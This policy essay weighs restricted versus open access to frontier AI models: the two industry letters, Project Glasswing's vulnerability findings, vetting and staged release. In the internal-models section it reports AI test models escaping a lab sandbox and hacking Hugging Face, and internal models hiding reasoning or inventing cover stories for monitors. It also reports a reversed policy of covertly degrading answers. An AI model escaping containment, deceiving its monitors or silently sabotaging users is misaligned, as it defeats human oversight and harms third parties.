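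Public evidence is more limited for biology than for computer security. Amodei says he is worried about the danger of engineered viruses and wants rigorous tests to settle the question.

### The two industry letters

In late July 2026, people in the AI industry published two open letters four days apart. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) appeared on July 24 with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mozilla and the security company CrowdStrike. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but Anthropic did not sign.

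The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that defenders "need access to models with comparable capabilities" to those attackers use. They also point out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They ask the US government to avoid premature restrictions on open models, expand access to compute, and invest in shared datasets and testing tools.

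The point about defenders is strong in computer security because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, and a developer who fixes one protects everyone who installs the update. It is much weaker in biology, where knowing how to make a virus does not provide a vaccine or a factory to produce one.

Employees of AI companies signed the other letter, "Pacing the Frontier", as individuals. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 of the 1,134 signatories on the first day withheld their names. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They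 do not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder, they want to be able to slow development because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

The letters are compatible because one concerns who can use and modify models, and the other concerns how fast companies develop them. OpenAI signed the first, and its chief scientist signed the second. Neither group asks the government to restrict access, although supporters of restriction can reasonably argue that a slowdown would be easier to arrange among five developers than among 50.

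Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the first 25 signatories sells access to a closed frontier model, although Microsoft resells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Companies with closed models gain if new rules burden their open competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of this kind of regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, objects to both letters because a government scheme for pacing could let the companies that build frontier models define the dangers and write the rules.

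### Who got access to Mythos

Project Glasswing is the largest trial so far of restricting a model while sharing it with defenders. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits across the whole group.

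On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives two criteria: a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic, and the organisation meets Anthropic's security requirements. For most of the new members, "catastrophic" meant that an attack might affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders cannot check how it applied these criteria. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among the organisations with access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

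A week later, Anthropic split its next release in two. Everyone could use Claude Fable 5, but safeguards passed high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Only vetted users could access Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions. The company expected Fable's safeguards to catch some legitimate security work too, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

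Anthropic still divides its top models this way. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the same starting prices for Mythos and Fable 5.2, but only vetted organisations can buy Mythos, so a hospital without approval has to use Fable even if it can pay for Mythos.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

The partners found flaws quickly. An update in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by May 22. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Most partners do not publish their fixes, so outsiders cannot count them all.

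The record is easier to follow for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, and the table gives the figures for November 2.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched after the report | 629 |

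Maintainers had patched flaws from about 12% of the reports Anthropic sent them. They may have patched a higher share of confirmed flaws, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review and some of those are probably mistaken.

A critical report, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 fixes, rather than 629. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), 217 is the number of flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a patch. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain its sharp tone.

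VulnCheck's criticism of the reports' quality is more serious. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws, rated six as minor, and not yet assessed the other nine. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real, but that figure covers only a sixth of all findings and includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers have decided not to fix.

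VulnCheck also argues that the danger was exaggerated, since attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. But attacks would probably also be rare if defenders found the flaws first, so this figure is weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated.

Too few people are available to check and repair software flaws. Anthropic has confirmed some flaws that it has not yet reported because it lacks the staff, and some maintainers have asked it to slow down. Models cannot yet repair flaws reliably. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on patching six serious flaws, using the looser safeguards that vetted users get. Both models rarely produced a complete patch that left the rest of the program working as before.

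Companies with paid staff patched more flaws with a weaker model. Anthropic reported in May that customers of its scanning product had used the public Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers patched by November. The companies' flaws may have been less serious, and a company can change its own code without a long disclosure process. Still, paying maintainers would probably do more for security now than giving more organisations access to Mythos. Alongside the $100 million in credits, Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source organisations. At $100 an hour, the donation would pay for about eight hours of work on each of the 5,087 reports.

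### How long a restriction can help

Restricting one company's model works only until others have something similar. In June, Anthropic expected many AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Open-weight models are about half a year behind in cyber skills. The law firm Mishcon de Reya doubts that restrictions can stop sophisticated attackers at all.

A few months' head start is still valuable if defenders use it, but open-source maintainers have used only part of theirs. They patched 629 flaws in just under seven months, or about 90 a month. At that rate, the other 4,458 reports would take about four years. The actual time should be shorter, since Anthropic sent many of the reports recently and some are false, but the maintainers are unlikely to finish before a comparable open-weight model appears.

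The head start also reached few defenders. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos in June, or at most one in a thousand. A small hospital that runs unpatched software benefits from Cisco's access to Mythos only if Cisco makes that software and the hospital installs the update.

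Delay could be more useful in biology, because each extra year gives governments time to stockpile protective equipment and improve vaccine production. But the delay would have to apply to every capable developer, including those in China. Amodei accepts that testing would need to be global and thinks China might agree, because biological weapons threaten it too.

### Whether few developers are easier to oversee

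There is a reasonable argument for centralising access, although Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, calls the instinct to do so "one of the least examined assumptions in the AI debate". A regulator could keep inspectors permanently at five companies but not at 500. If each developer had an independent 2% chance a year of letting a dangerous model escape or be stolen, the chance of at least one failure would be about 10% a year with five developers (1 − 0.98⁵) and 64% with 50.

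This calculation leaves out the harm that each failure causes. If a thousand hospitals use one provider's agent, a single fault can affect them all. It also leaves out what the developers may do with their power. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* gives the example of an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when users seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski argues that "good intentions are not a governance system" and objects that the company assumed the decision was its own to make.

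Concentrating development in a few companies makes inspection easier, but the safety benefit depends on inspectors having the power to stop a release and a duty to explain their decisions. American companies let the government test their models under a framework that is officially voluntary, and the government has not published its terms.

Konwinski takes the dangers seriously and accepts some limits on openness. The essay proposes a research commons where academics and companies would share state-of-the-art models and frontier-scale computing, paid for with public and charitable money. The commons would have less money than the leading companies, but it would let more researchers look for those companies' mistakes. It could limit dangerous experiments to approved researchers, so it is compatible with restricting public access.

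### Keeping the strongest models internal

Some people would go further than vetted access. Mills reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, and researchers elsewhere, are debating whether the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use only. Others want the companies to stop training new frontier models. Some see a compromise in giving outsiders narrower products for business, science or mathematics while keeping the full model inside the company.

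Restricting a model to internal use would reduce misuse by outsiders. A criminal could not look for ways around its safeguards, train another model on its answers or ask it to plan an attack. The remaining human threats would be the company's own staff and anyone who stole the model.

The same policy would widen the gap between the company and everyone else. Suppose an internal model lets a company do a year's research in a month. After one month the company is 11 months ahead of a rival working at the old speed, and its lead grows for as long as it keeps the model to itself. A public release would let customers and competitors share some of the gain. The company could also use the model in positional tasks, such as negotiating with suppliers, who would have no comparable agent and might not know they were facing one.

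An internal model can also cause harm without any outside user. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two test models had escaped a lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company, according to CNN. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the company was Hugging Face and that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe."

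Restricting a model to internal use for a short period is easy to defend when the developer has not finished testing the model or cannot control it. If the restriction were permanent, the public would have to trust a company with a capability that the company considers too dangerous for anyone else. At a minimum, independent testers should have access to the model, and the company should report what it uses the model for. An outside body should also review the restriction every few months, so that a safety measure does not become a commercial advantage unnoticed.

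### Different risks for different forms of access

The argument for restriction is much stronger for some forms of access than for others.

| Form of access | How the provider can limit misuse | What it makes sense to restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Tests and safeguards before release; almost nothing afterwards | Models that would give attackers a dangerous new capability |
| Monitored API | Block requests, keep records, close accounts | Particular requests and users |
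| Shared sandbox | Isolate agents and control who can download the tasks | Tasks that teach agents to attack |
| Public baseline agent | Limit its tools and the websites it can act on | Very little, if anyone can already download the model |

The danger of releasing a model's weights depends on how much the model adds to what attackers already have. If it is no better at hacking than one people downloaded last year, releasing it adds little danger. But a developer could not recall a model that turned out to be the first that can help an amateur make a virus. Developers should therefore test a model after retraining it to remove its safeguards, since some users will do the same.

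A provider that offers a model through an API can refuse some requests and answer others. People find ways around these safeguards, but the provider can fix a weakness for every user at once. This control reduces users' privacy, because a provider can detect a slow, careful attack only if it keeps records. In July 2026, Anthropic required security professionals who wanted looser safeguards to let it retain their data.

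A shared simulation of a benefits office is harmless because agents trained in it learn to fill in claims. A simulation of a hospital's network that rewards agents for breaking in would help both defenders and attackers. A public body could publish the benefits simulation and let only approved teams use the hospital one. After the attack on Hugging Face, it should also assume that a strong agent may try to leave its sandbox.

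The case for restriction hardly applies to a public agent that fills in forms using an open-weight model, because an attacker could download the same model and run it without supervision. The operator can prevent misuse by limiting the agent's tools. It can let the agent open public offices' websites and send messages for its user, but give it no tools for scanning networks or running programs. The operator then doesn't need to read people's conversations to prevent misuse, and can encrypt users' records.

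### Staged release and vetted access

Several designs lie between releasing everything and releasing nothing. A staged release could work like this:

1. Outside experts test the model for dangerous capabilities, with and without its safeguards.
2. Vetted defenders use it for a fixed period, perhaps three months, and repair what they find.
3. Everyone gets access through an API that blocks the most dangerous requests.
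4. The developer may publish the weights once testers find that this would add little to what attackers can already do.

The fixed period needs a default end date, which the developer could extend only by giving evidence to an outside body. Otherwise a company could keep finding reasons to wait while selling the restricted model to selected customers.

Vetted access can also last indefinitely, at a level that depends on the user. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers of access for security professionals. Customers can apply on any paid plan but not on the free one. OpenAI has also vetted security researchers and organisations and given some of them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards.

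AI companies currently do most of the vetting themselves. They know their models best and can close an account within minutes, but they are choosing among their own customers, partners and competitors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, had access to Mythos from the first day, while other organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for it. Even if Anthropic chose purely on merit, a small security firm that lost business to CrowdStrike in those months would have had no way to check the decision or appeal it.

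Governments can verify identities and consult intelligence about foreign buyers, and voters can hold governments responsible. Governments did some vetting for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. However, officials may favour political allies, a realistic concern after the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic. A national government may also neglect foreign hospitals and volunteer programmers, even though its own citizens depend on software those programmers maintain.

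An independent body seems the best choice to decide who gets access. Anthropic suggested in April 2026 that such a body might eventually be the ideal home for projects like Glasswing. Legislators could decide which capabilities require vetting, and the body could decide which users qualify. It would publish its criteria and give written reasons for every refusal. Companies could still suspend a user immediately, subject to appeal. All the leading developers should fund the body through a compulsory fee, so that none could threaten to withdraw its money. The body should also reserve places for small hospitals and open-source projects, which cannot afford two months of lobbying.
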